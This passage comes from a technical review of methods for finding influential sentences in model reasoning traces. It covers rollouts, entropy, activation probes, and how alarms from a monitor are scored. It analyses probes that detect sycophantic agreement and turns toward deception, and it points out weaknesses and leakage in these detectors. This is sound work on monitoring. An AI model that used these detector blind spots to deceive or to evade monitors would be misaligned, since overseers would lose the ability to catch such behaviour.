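**Length and position** can predict a label without any information about the reasoning. In the Qwen3 study, incorrect traces typically became unrecoverable 70–75% of the way through, so a rule that always picks a late step is a strong baseline, and the study's probes struggled to beat it. The rule can't be used live because it needs the trace's final length, but a detector that performs worse has not shown that it learned much beyond length and position.

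Another check is to compare steps at similar positions. The larger model's probe predicted a probability of success 0.035 lower at the failing step than at the other steps of the same trace. When Subhnil and colleagues compared the failing step only with steps at a similar relative position, the difference shrank to 0.005. For the smaller model, it fell from 0.021 to 0.002, which they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent response to the failing step was therefore due to how far the trace had progressed.

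**The wording of the trace** can also account for much of a probe's performance. The same team built a text-only classifier from eleven simple features, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model backtracks. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with 0.81 for the probe in both cases. The probe's advantage was smaller than the required 0.05 for both models.

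That result depended on the choice of baseline. A simpler classifier, logistic regression, reached only 0.75 and 0.74 with the same eleven features. If the researchers had used only that baseline, the probe would have cleared the margin for both models, and they would have concluded that the activations contained considerably more information than the text.

**Splitting the data by trace instead of by problem** lets a detector memorise problems. With four traces per problem, a random split puts nearly every test problem in the training set too. When Subhnil and colleagues tried this deliberately, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC barely reflected the leak, rising by less than 0.01. For the smaller model, though, the leak more than doubled the difference between the probe's miss rates on failures with a single fatal step and on failures that remained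 recoverable throughout. That difference rose from 0.037 to 0.085, past the 0.08 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth reporting.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes an 80/20 split of labelled steps. Taken literally, this would put neighbouring sentences from the same trace in both the training and test sets. The paper also reports each probe's best test accuracy at any point in training, which tends to make the figures slightly too high.

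**Labels derived from activations** may be a poor test, because a probe that predicts them from activations might only reproduce the labelling method. This concern also applies to the same paper, which uses gradients inside the model to choose which steps to try removing. To check, the researchers created new labels by trying removals in random order. The probes were 75–83% accurate on these labels, comparable to the original results, and 50% accurate on completely random labels. This is good evidence that the probes detect whether a step can be removed rather than a quirk of the gradients. It doesn't show that they detect influence, because whether a step can be removed depends on the text that follows it.

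A method can also share data with its labels in less obvious ways. Subhnil and colleagues replayed a search using their stored rollouts and found the failing step to within two steps in 80% of traces. They warn against comparing this figure with a probe's accuracy, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the right answer. A fair comparison would need fresh rollouts for the search.

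Selecting test cases with hindsight makes the test easier than a live detector's task. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the removal study began with 4,886 mathematics problems and kept 938. It dropped a problem if, for example, the model got the answer wrong, ran out of space, or could usually answer without reasoning. In the remaining traces, it discarded everything after the reasoning was sufficient for the answer and left steps of middling importance unlabelled. The probe's test therefore covered only about a quarter of the steps in those traces. A live detector has to score every step, including those in traces that are going wrong.

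Leaving steps of middling importance out of the test raises the measured accuracy even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true importance and both follow bell curves. If it has to sort all steps into a more important and a less important half, it will be right 67% of the time. If the test includes only the top and bottom quarters by true importance, it will be right 76% of the time.

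### Scoring alarms in time

Someone monitoring a model usually acts on the first alarm, so a test should also score each trace as a sequence of events. Rollouts locate the event, for example the first jump of more than 0.3. The researcher chooses how long after the event an alarm still counts.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detected | The first alarm comes at the event or within the window after it |
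| Early alarm | The first alarm comes before the event |
| Late alarm | The first alarm comes after the window has closed |
| Missed | The trace contains an event, but there is no alarm |
| False alarm | There is an alarm in a trace without an event |
| Detection delay | Amount of text between the event and the alarm |
| Lead time | Amount of text between the alarm and the end of the trace |

Suppose a trace of 144 sentences has its only jump at sentence 60, and the window is two sentences. A first alarm at sentence 61 counts as a detection, with a delay of one sentence and a lead time of 83. A first alarm at sentence 55 is early, even if another follows at sentence 60.

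Per-sentence AUROC can rank detectors in the opposite order from how well they time their first alarm. In a 144-sentence rollout where only sentence 60 is positive, one detector's score might stay low until sentence 60, jump there, and then rise slowly until the end. With the right threshold, this detector raises its first alarm exactly at sentence 60. But sentence 60 scores higher than the 59 earlier sentences and lower than the 84 later ones, so the AUROC is 59/143, or 0.41. Another detector might score sentence 60 above everything except five sentences near the start. Its AUROC is 138/143, or 0.97, but any threshold low enough to flag sentence 60 also produces an early alarm.

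The window also needs a baseline. Subhnil and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it lies within two steps of the failing step. In a 20-step trace, this window covers five steps, so a random guess would be correct about 25% of the time. Each of their steps has at least 400 tokens, so a prediction counted as correct can be off by 800 tokens or more. Scalena and colleagues use a far stricter window of two sentences.

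Average delay can mislead because it only covers traces with an alarm. A detector that catches a few obvious cases and misses the rest can have a very short average delay, so a study should report delay together with the share of events detected. Scalena and colleagues report both, along with early alarms and misses, but they define delay as a number of steps and print it as a percentage, so its size is unclear. They don't report lead time, but they report a closely related measure, the share of reasoning tokens that stopping at the alarm would save.

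Event metrics don't measure false alarms if every test trace contains an event. The test set should therefore include traces without events, in the same proportion as the model produces them.

### Can edited reasoning replace rollouts?

Some researchers avoid rollouts by corrupting part of a finished trace, for example by changing its numbers, and then asking the model for an answer. If the answer changes, they conclude that the corrupted part mattered. This takes far less compute than resampling, but the result can depend on where the trace states its answer.

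*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tests how corrupting parts of worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems affects a model's accuracy. The solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and most of the effect came from that line rather than from the reasoning before it. Corrupting the final third of each solution reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had no measurable effect. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop 19 times smaller. The exact ratio is uncertain because the original figures come from a sample of 100 problems and the later ones from 300.

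In a second experiment, the reasoning and the answer line conflicted. The model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted and the answer line was correct, but only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the answer line was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the reasoning.

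The reasoning can still be useful while a model writes it. Garcia also stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. The model needed the steps to find the answer, but it mostly copied the answer once a finished text stated one.

For a live detector, labels from corrupted text would therefore often mark the wrong sentence as influential. In the five-sentence example, changing sentence 5 to "So the answer is 43" would probably change the model's answer, but corrupting or deleting sentence 3 probably would not, even though sentence 3 was far more influential.

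The effect is weaker in some larger models. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong answer line 1% of the time, but Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time, so size isn't the only factor. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and most of the solutions were short texts that the tested model had not written. Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong answer about as often when tested on solutions it had written itself.

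For corruption studies, Garcia recommends checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the text instead of just one. Researchers can then repeat the test without the answer line to see how much of the result came from copying.

The confound may also affect the corruption test by Scalena and colleagues. With half the numbers altered, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 27% of runs when the changes came before the settling point and in 72% when they came after it. But in the first condition, the researchers also removed all the text after the settling point. If the model first states its answer at that point, the changes could corrupt the only copy, while the second condition left the original statement for the model to copy. Their main evidence for a settling point doesn't depend on this comparison, because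 it comes from cutting traces off without altering them.

Corruption is therefore useful for studying how a model reads a finished text. But even with the controls, it isn't a sound substitute for rollouts as the ground truth for influence, because it holds the later text fixed.

### Changing the flagged sentence

A more direct test is to change the sentence that triggered an alarm, have the model regenerate everything after it, and check whether the outcome changes. The fairest way to change the sentence is to have the model generate a new one from the same preceding text. Comparing the outcomes of these continuations with those that keep the original sentence gives its influence, as defined earlier.

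If the researcher writes the replacement for a sentence, the test measures the effect of the new sentence rather than the influence of the original. Swapping sentence 2 for "So the answer is 41" would lower the success rate sharply because of the new sentence, although sentence 2 itself had almost no influence. Anyone who uses a fixed replacement, such as a warning or a hint, should therefore also insert it at unflagged sentences in similar positions. The results support the detector only if the replacement has a larger effect at flagged sentences.

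Testing alarms this way takes little compute because the aim is to measure their average effect, not to label each sentence. With 200 alarms and 10 rollouts on each side of every flagged sentence, the sampling error of the average change is at most 0.016. This requires 4,000 rollouts, or about 8 million tokens for traces like those in *Thought Anchors*, which is fewer tokens than fully resampling one such trace.

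If the detector doesn't predict a direction, helpful and harmful changes can cancel out when averaged across alarms. To avoid this, the evaluator can split each alarm's rollouts into two halves, calculate the change in each half, and multiply the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the average product estimates the average squared change without being inflated by noise.

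This test shows whether the sentences a detector flags are influential, but it is a poor way to find influential sentences that the detector missed. In the base-rate example, 782 of the 1,000 sentences triggered no alarm, and only 6 of those were influential. A random sample of 100 unflagged sentences would contain fewer than one influential sentence on average, and finding it would take many rollouts at each sentence. A study therefore still needs dense rollouts on some complete traces to measure misses, even if it uses interventions for everything else.

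## Do moments of high uncertainty mark the influential tokens?

The simplest score to put through such a test is the model's own uncertainty about its next token. Where the model could easily have written something else, the outcome may depend on what it happens to write. Next-token entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ_v p(v | prefix) · log p(v | prefix)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when one token is certain and ln n when n tokens are equally likely. Suppose that in the five-sentence example, after the words "There are 25 multiples of", the model gives "4" a probability of 0.98 and two other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is then 0.11. At the start of sentence 3, the model might give "Some" 0.40, "So" 0.35 and "Adding" 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.08.

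No other online signal requires less computation than uncertainty, because the model already has to compute token probabilities to draw a token. However, serving software often returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches at uncertain positions, computes entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens, which makes its estimates slightly too low.

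### What low entropy rules out

As shown earlier, V before a token is the weighted average of its possible values afterwards. For a token that the model draws with probability p, this gives

change in V = (1 − p) · (V after − V other)

where "V other" is the average value after all the alternatives. The last bracket lies between −1 and 1, so a token with probability p can't change V by more than 1 − p. The "4" above can change it by at most 0.02. If "Some" always leads to the remark about the overlap and the other two openings never do, its influence is 0.6 × (0.86 − 0.06) = 0.48, the whole effect of sentence 3.

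A token the model was almost certain to write therefore has almost no influence, in the sense used here. A token the model was uncertain about may have a lot of influence or none, depending on whether the alternatives lead to different outcomes, which entropy does not measure.

### The case from training

Much of the interest in entropy comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The team called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

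They then trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. They compared training on all tokens with training on only the 20% with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-8B, the two performed about equally well. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on only the high-entropy tokens raised scores by 4.8 points on AIME 2025 and 5.2 on AIME 2024, compared with training on all tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 11.0 and 7.7 points. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

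This is strong evidence that high-entropy tokens are useful for training, but their effect on a single output is a separate question. The training method gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it never measures what a particular token did. Near-certain tokens also leave training little to change, since their probability can hardly rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how far reinforcement learning moved its log-probability on mathematical text. That correlation describes where training changes a model, and training can greatly shift the probabilities of two synonyms without affecting the answer.

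Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature separately for high-entropy positions and the rest. Lowering it at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere, and raising it there worked much better than raising it elsewhere. This is closer to a causal test, and it shows that variety at high-entropy positions helps overall. But because it alters hundreds of positions at once, it can't identify the few that decided an attempt's outcome.

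### Entropy where the success rate drops

*Cliff Tokens*, by Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), compares entropy with rollouts at individual tokens. They ran 64 rollouts at every token position for seven models on 230 mathematics problems, which took 4,047 GPU-hours. A cliff token is one where the measured success rate falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. They sorted the cliffs by whether the model had drawn its most probable token and whether entropy was above 0.056. Below that threshold, the top token has a probability of more than 0.99.

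| Model | Near-certain tokens, share of all tokens | Share of cliffs | Uncertain positions with a less probable token drawn, share of all tokens | Share of cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 48% | 3.1% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 45% | 2.7% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 22% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 9% | 3.6% | 62% |

Across the seven models, draws of a token other than the model's top choice were 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. Uncertain positions where the model drew its top choice were only 0.9 to 1.5 times as common. Most of the signal therefore comes from which token the model drew. A detector can use this signal with almost no extra computation by scoring the drawn token's surprisal, −log p, just after the draw.

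The near-certain cliffs must be sampling noise or some other artefact of the measurement, so they aren't evidence of a serious failure of entropy. A token with a probability above 0.99 can't lower V by more than 0.01, and a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 0.18. Ko and colleagues instead conclude that errors shift from unlucky draws to confident ones as models get larger, because the share of near-certain cliffs grows with model size in the Qwen3 and Llama families.

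Noise could easily produce them. When V is near 0.5, a token with no effect passes the test about 3 times in 1,000, and a trace can contain thousands of tokens. If false cliffs are spread across kinds of token in proportion to how common each kind is, they make up roughly 69% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B, 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. The trend with size may reflect longer traces or fewer real drops, rather than a change in how models fail.

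Some cliff tokens do lower the chance of success. When Llama-3.1-8B generated fresh continuations on one benchmark, it succeeded 60% of the time starting just before its first cliff token and 23% of the time starting just after it. But for Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, keeping the token made little difference at several sample sizes.

### High entropy without influence

A model that is split evenly between two synonyms has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, which exceeds the 0.672 threshold for a forking token in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give an example with the candidates "company" and "company's". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) similarly finds that many frequent low-probability tokens are openers like "Okay" and "Alright", which can replace one another without changing the reasoning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through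 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

Entropy is also sometimes high after the outcome has settled, because the model can still word the rest in different ways. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates this with a trace by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, using 16 rollouts at each of 128 line breaks. The ten breaks with the highest entropy accounted for a total change in V of 0.44, and six of them came after V had reached 1. Ten breaks chosen by shifts in the model's forced answers accounted for 1.56. One trace chosen as an illustration is weak evidence, but scores based on the model's current answer also outperformed entropy in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that the paper tested.

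In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that entropy has no relation to a token's causal role. They trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, then studied "rock tokens", the vocabulary items on which the two models still persistently disagreed after training. They banned each of 200 candidates from the student's entire output, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. On both benchmarks, the correlation between a token's entropy and the effect of banning it was below 0.07 in absolute value, whether they used the student's entropy or the teacher's.

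This is weak evidence about influence. Banning a word everywhere doesn't isolate the influence of one token in one place, and the model can often use a synonym instead. The measurements are also mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues found seven pillars on one benchmark and three on the other, but chance alone would produce about ten significant results on each, and none of the pillars remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. They point out that all ten bans lowered accuracy, which would be unlikely by chance if the tests were independent. But all the bans on a benchmark are compared with the same baseline accuracy, so a baseline that was high by chance would make every ban look more harmful. With an outcome this noisy, even a good predictor would show a correlation close to zero.

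### Averaging over a window

One proposed repair is to look for uncertainty that lasts. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, average the entropy over w consecutive tokens:

H̄(t) = (1/w) · Σ H(τ), for τ from t to t + w − 1

They report that windows of 4 to 8 tokens identify "reasoning-critical" tokens better than single-token entropy does, and that windows of 16 to 32 dilute the signal. Because the window includes later tokens, a live detector has to wait w − 1 tokens for the score, which is a small delay. A larger problem is that "reasoning-critical" describes a token's role in the text, illustrated with words such as "assume" and "conclude", and the earlier examples showed that wording is a poor guide to influence.

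Averaging also can't distinguish a synonym from a real fork that takes a single token. If the model is evenly split between two tokens and then certain of the next three, the four-token average is 0.17, whether the split is between "company" and "company's" or between "add" and "subtract". A window helps only if further uncertainty tends to follow real forks but not synonyms.

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) gives some indirect support for that. It found that the four highest-entropy tokens of a trace could all lie in one short stretch, and that branching according to sentence-level entropy gave a better pass rate than branching at those tokens. Forcing the token-level picks apart did not eliminate the difference, so better spacing doesn't fully explain the improvement. The higher pass rate shows that the branches helped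 find correct answers, but it doesn't show how many of the chosen sentences had changed V.

### Adding a few rollouts

Rollouts address this weakness by measuring whether the alternatives lead to different outcomes. Pang and colleagues' rollout-based forking token detection works as follows.

1. Take the five positions in a finished response with the highest entropy.
2. At each one, replace the token with each of the three most probable alternatives.
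3. Sample ten continuations from every replacement.
4. Call the position a fork if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original response.

This takes 150 continuations per response. It removes synonyms if the outcome is otherwise stable, but it never samples continuations from the *original* token. If the answer is still undecided at that point, continuations will often differ from the original response whichever token comes next. For example, if 40% of continuations give a different answer with the original token and with each of three replacements, the position has no influence. With ten continuations per replacement, it still has about a 42% chance of passing the test. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) uses a better design, which replaces a token with its most probable alternative and samples continuations from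 both versions.

Pang and colleagues test only five positions, chosen by entropy, so their rollouts can't find a fork outside those five. They don't report how many of the five usually fail the test, so we don't know how large the synonym problem is in their data. The procedure also can't detect forks during generation, because it needs the whole response to rank positions. A live version would use a fixed threshold and pause to sample continuations whenever entropy exceeded it.

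### Entropy as a first filter

The filter is most reliable for discarding tokens. In the data from Ko and colleagues, 64–78% of all tokens were near-certain draws, none of which could have changed V by more than 0.01. Skipping them saves rollouts and misses almost no single-token forks.

Filtering by entropy still leaves far too many tokens to treat each one as an alarm. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, the top 20% by entropy is about 840 tokens. As shown earlier, the expected number of changes of 0.3 or more is at most 2.8 per trace, so on average at most one in 300 of these alarms could mark a change that large. Running 100 rollouts at each would take about 177 million tokens, nearly six times as many as resampling at every sentence. The filter doesn't narrow down the sentences either, since an average sentence in such a trace has 29 tokens and would contain about six of the 840. An estimate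 of V would help, because a detector could then ignore high entropy once the outcome has settled.

The entropy filter can also miss influence that builds up over many low-entropy tokens. The limit of 1 − p applies to whole sentences, where p is the probability of the exact sentence. If a sentence has 60 tokens, each with probability 0.995, the sentence has a probability of 0.74 and can change V by up to 0.26, even though none of its tokens would pass the filter.

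Entropy may stay low for a long time while a model confidently follows a wrong approach. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), many of Gemma-4-31B-IT's wrong attempts at a set of image-based questions were long and had low average entropy. With a different harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones, so low average entropy isn't a reliable sign of failure either.

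These stretches without a signal don't necessarily contain missed forks. If V is already 0.05 and the model is nearly certain of each next token, the text it is writing has little effect on the outcome, and the decisive step either came earlier or never existed. Similarly, if a car seller chooses to deceive in 98% of attempts, that choice can raise the probability of deception by at most 0.02. An influence detector would find almost nothing there, although a monitor should certainly flag the plan.

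## Can a probe on the model's activations recognise an influential sentence as it is written?

Entropy shows whether the model could easily have written something else, but not whether that would have mattered. A probe might do better because it reads the activations, which represent the text so far in the form the model uses to continue it. In the five-sentence example, if the remark about the overlap changes how the model continues, the activations should contain some sign of the change by the end of that sentence.

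### How such a probe is built

Building a probe means choosing which tokens and layers it reads and which label it learns to predict. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token, so a 29-token sentence produces almost 3 million activations. Three studies condense these activations in different ways and predict different labels. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* predicts whether a reasoning step can be removed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) looks for sentences that lead a model to agree with a user's mistake. Merrill and Srivastava look for jumps towards deception.

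| Target | Tokens | Layers | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable steps | all tokens in the step, averaged | all | neural network with 128 hidden units |
| Agreement with a mistake | last token of the sentence | one, chosen from the last quarter | weighted sum |
| Deception | last token of the sentence | the last one | decision trees |

All three can produce a score as soon as a sentence ends, because causal attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The activations at a sentence are therefore the same whether the model has just written it or a researcher feeds the finished trace back through the model. However, causal attention only restricts the probe's input. The labels and the choice of sentences for training and testing can still depend on later text.

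Even the largest of these probes requires little computation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaging over tokens leaves about 100,000 numbers, and the network multiplies each of them by 128 weights. This takes about 26 million operations per sentence, or roughly 1 million per token including the averaging, compared with about 14 billion per token for the model itself. The weighted sum takes only about 7,000 operations per sentence. Attention weights are less convenient as an input because fast serving software often computes attention without storing them.

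### Probing for steps that the model can't do without

The removability study used five reasoning models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, and two sets of hard mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. Its labels come from finding a small core of steps that still leads to the right answer. A candidate core has to pass two tests. It is *sufficient* if the model, forced to answer straight after it, is right in at least four of five samples. It is *attainable* if the shortened text would not be too surprising for the model to write:

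attainability = 1 − [PPL(core) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full trace)]

PPL is perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. The score is 1 if the core has the same perplexity as the full trace and 0 if it has the same perplexity as stating the answer immediately. The score must be at least 0.8, so the search cannot keep only the answer.

The search first uses gradients to discard steps with little direct or indirect effect on the last step, and labels them "removable". It then removes the remaining steps one at a time, starting with those that have the weakest effect, and restores any step whose removal makes either test fail. It labels the steps that remain "important" and leaves those removed in this second stage unlabelled.

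Random guessing would be right half the time. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on HARP and that of a version in which the model saw only the step, without the question or the earlier reasoning.

| Model | With the preceding text | Step alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5% | 72.7% |
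| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6% | 70.5% |

On MATH-500, accuracy was between 80.5% and 83.8% with the preceding text. Across both sets of problems, removing that text lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, a wider range than the 10–20% given in the paper's discussion. Context should matter, because a calculation that is essential in one trace can be a repetition in another.

The study also tested how well a much larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could classify the steps from the text. It reached at most 60%, although it could read the whole chain of reasoning, including steps that came after the one it was judging. But it had no training examples, while the probe learned from thousands. Its instructions also defined the categories by whether a later sentence would lose its logical basis without the step, whereas the labels depend on whether the model can still produce the answer without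 it. These definitions can disagree because a model can often fill in a missing calculation, even one that is logically necessary.

The 60% is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the information. A fairer comparison is with ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained on the same labels. It did better with context than without, but still worse than the probe. This suggests that a simple classifier can extract the information more easily from activations than from text. The paper concludes that activations contain more information than tokens, but as noted earlier, activations can't contain more information than the prefix they come from.

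Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. The researchers fed traces written by one model through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For every pair of models, this probe predicted the first model's labels about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. The researchers take this as a sign that models represent importance in similar ways. The result also suggests that the probe does not depend on information found only inside the model that wrote the text, such as a plan it has not yet written down. If so, someone without access to a model's activations could run its output through an open model and probe that one instead, though this would take far more compute than probing activations that already exist.

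Simple properties of the text explain some of the probe's success, but probably not most of it. A linear regression on position, length, the number of figures, repetition and similar features predicted influence better than chance, but much worse than the probe did. Part of that gap may be because the probe was a neural network, which is more flexible than a linear regression. Activations from a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing about language, were also enough to predict influence better than chance.

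### What the removability test borrows from hindsight

The probe's input is available while the model is writing, but the researchers used hindsight to select the test cases. Each of these choices kept out of the test a difficulty that a live detector would face.

| Choice in the study | Difficulty for a live detector |
|---|---|
| Only traces with a correct answer | It has to score traces that are going wrong, and does not know which those are |
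| No sentences that state the answer | It will encounter such sentences, and later activations will reflect them |
| A cut at the point where the model can first give the answer | It does not know where that point is, and has to score everything after it |
| Only clearly removable or clearly important steps | It has to score the ambiguous ones too |
| Equal numbers of both kinds | Important steps are a minority in a complete trace |

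On HARP, the text before the cut made up 64% of the average trace for GPT-OSS-20B and only 34% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. The probe never trained on the rest, much of which is checking and restating. Removing the sentences that state the answer also means that the model computed its activations over an edited text, and these may differ from its activations during ordinary generation.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, important steps make up about 12% of the steps in a HARP trace. Even if the probe kept its 82.5% accuracy on both important and unimportant steps throughout the trace, only about 39% of the steps it flagged would be important.

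Training on complete traces would solve part of the problem, but the labels would first need a new definition, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer has no core that leads to the right one. The researchers could instead test which steps support the answer the model gave.

Removability would still be the wrong target for detecting influence. In the five-sentence example, sentence 3 is the influential one, but deleting it afterwards has little effect. Sentences 2 and 4 had almost no influence, but they contain the figures 25, 16 and 8, so the search would probably label them important. A perfect removability probe would therefore flag sentences 2 and 4 and miss sentence 3.

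### Probing for agreement with a user's mistake

A probe that detects influence needs labels from rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, trained probes on importance scores from resampling, so its target is the closest to influence. Its abstract calls their accuracy "reliable" but gives no figure. It also argues that if activations predict the scores, the scores must reflect something real in the model's computation and not an artefact of the measurement. That doesn't quite follow, because a probe can also learn an artefact, such as one related to a sentence's position.

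Duszenko and colleagues give figures for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They took school science questions that a model could usually answer correctly when asked neutrally, and placed each one at the end of a conversation in which the user talked about personal circumstances or doubts and suggested a wrong answer. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user thought that tidal waves were the answer to a question about the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and switched to the user's answer.

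The study analysed over 200,000 rollouts, 20 from each prefix. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if writing it lowers the rate of correct answers by at least 0.5, and as a correct anchor if it raises the rate by at least 0.5. All other sentences are neutral. In the main result, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with 74–85% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Every sentence in that task is already known to be influential. Probes reached 73–78% when separating sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences, which is closer to what a live detector has to do.

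A preprint version, Duszenko (2026), *Sycophantic Anchors*, compares the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. That comparison uses anchors with a change of at least 0.2.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Sycophantic anchor or neutral | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Word counts, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
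| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

The probe was clearly better than word counts for only one of the four models. Word counts were about as good for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and considerably better for Falcon. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe led by 5.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.1 for the smaller one. Leads of that size are hard to interpret when the baseline is so simple.

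Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the missing information in a part of its architecture that the probe does not read. But the preprint contradicts itself on this point. It names layer 34 as the best layer, with 79.3% accuracy, and elsewhere reports that probes on layer 34 performed exactly at chance.

A bigger problem is that the labels mark too many sentences as anchors. By the earlier martingale argument, traces can contain at most one change of 0.5 or more on average. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Duszenko and colleagues count 1,462 sycophantic anchors and 360 correct anchors in 509 traces, or 3.6 per trace. They selected these traces from 1,101 responses, but the average would still be 1.7 if the others contained none. Sampling noise can't explain the excess either, because a sentence with no effect would pass the threshold only about twice in 1,000 cases.

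Many of these anchors can't fit the definition unless the rollouts followed different sampling rules from the traces, and nothing in the paper suggests they did. Some labels may reflect how likely a correct answer was at a given point rather than how much one sentence changed that likelihood. If so, the probes would still have learned something about sycophancy, but their accuracy would be little evidence that they can detect influence.

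### Strength and timing

The same study trained small neural networks and linear regressors to predict how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's suggestion. The neural networks explained 74% of the variance (R² = 0.74) for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 48% to 58% for the other three models. The linear regressors explained only 14% to 46%.

The regressors predict a forced answer, because the researchers obtained the target by appending "the answer is" after each sentence and comparing the probabilities of the options. They also predict the level at each sentence rather than the change between sentences, and a good estimate of the level can give a poor estimate of the change. With an R² of 0.74, the variance of the error is 26% of the variance of the levels. If the levels at neighbouring sentences have a correlation of 0.9 and the errors are independent, the true changes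 have 20% of the variance of the levels, while the errors in the estimated changes have 52%. Neighbouring errors are probably positively correlated, which would reduce the error in the estimated changes, but the published R² doesn't show by how much.

To find out when sycophancy becomes detectable, Duszenko and colleagues trained separate probes at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens leading up to the end of the anchor. Accuracy was 55–68% at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the end of the anchor. It rose five to eight times as fast over the last five tokens as over the first five. They interpret this as a bias that builds gradually and then solidifies. But the same pattern would appear if the probe mostly recognised the sentence from its words, since 30 tokens cover only one or two sentences. That would also fit the earlier result that nobody can know which way a fork will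 go before the model has sampled it.

At the last token of the prompt, the activations are identical for every sentence of the same trace, so the probe can't have distinguished those sentences from one another. Any accuracy above 50% there must come from differences between conversations. The published paper describes random 80/20 splits and doesn't mention keeping each conversation entirely in the training set or the test set, so the training set may have included sentences from the test conversations.

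*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids this by keeping all versions of a question together when it splits the data. It trains probes to predict how Gemma-2-9B-IT reacts to a disturbance in its reasoning, for example whether it carries an error forward. Dropping the grouping changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so the effect of a leak can be small. The probes read a token after the disturbance, which makes them slightly late for live detection.

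### Probing for a turn towards deception

Merrill and Srivastava base their labels on larger samples, with 50 continuations per prefix. Their test is also harder, because the probe has to work in a setting it was not trained on. They built five settings that give a model an incentive to deceive but do not tell it to, and they use a fixed rule to classify each outcome as deceptive or not.

| Setting | What counts as deceptive |
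|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | announcing a rank that does not match the cards played |
| Maze Guide | recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
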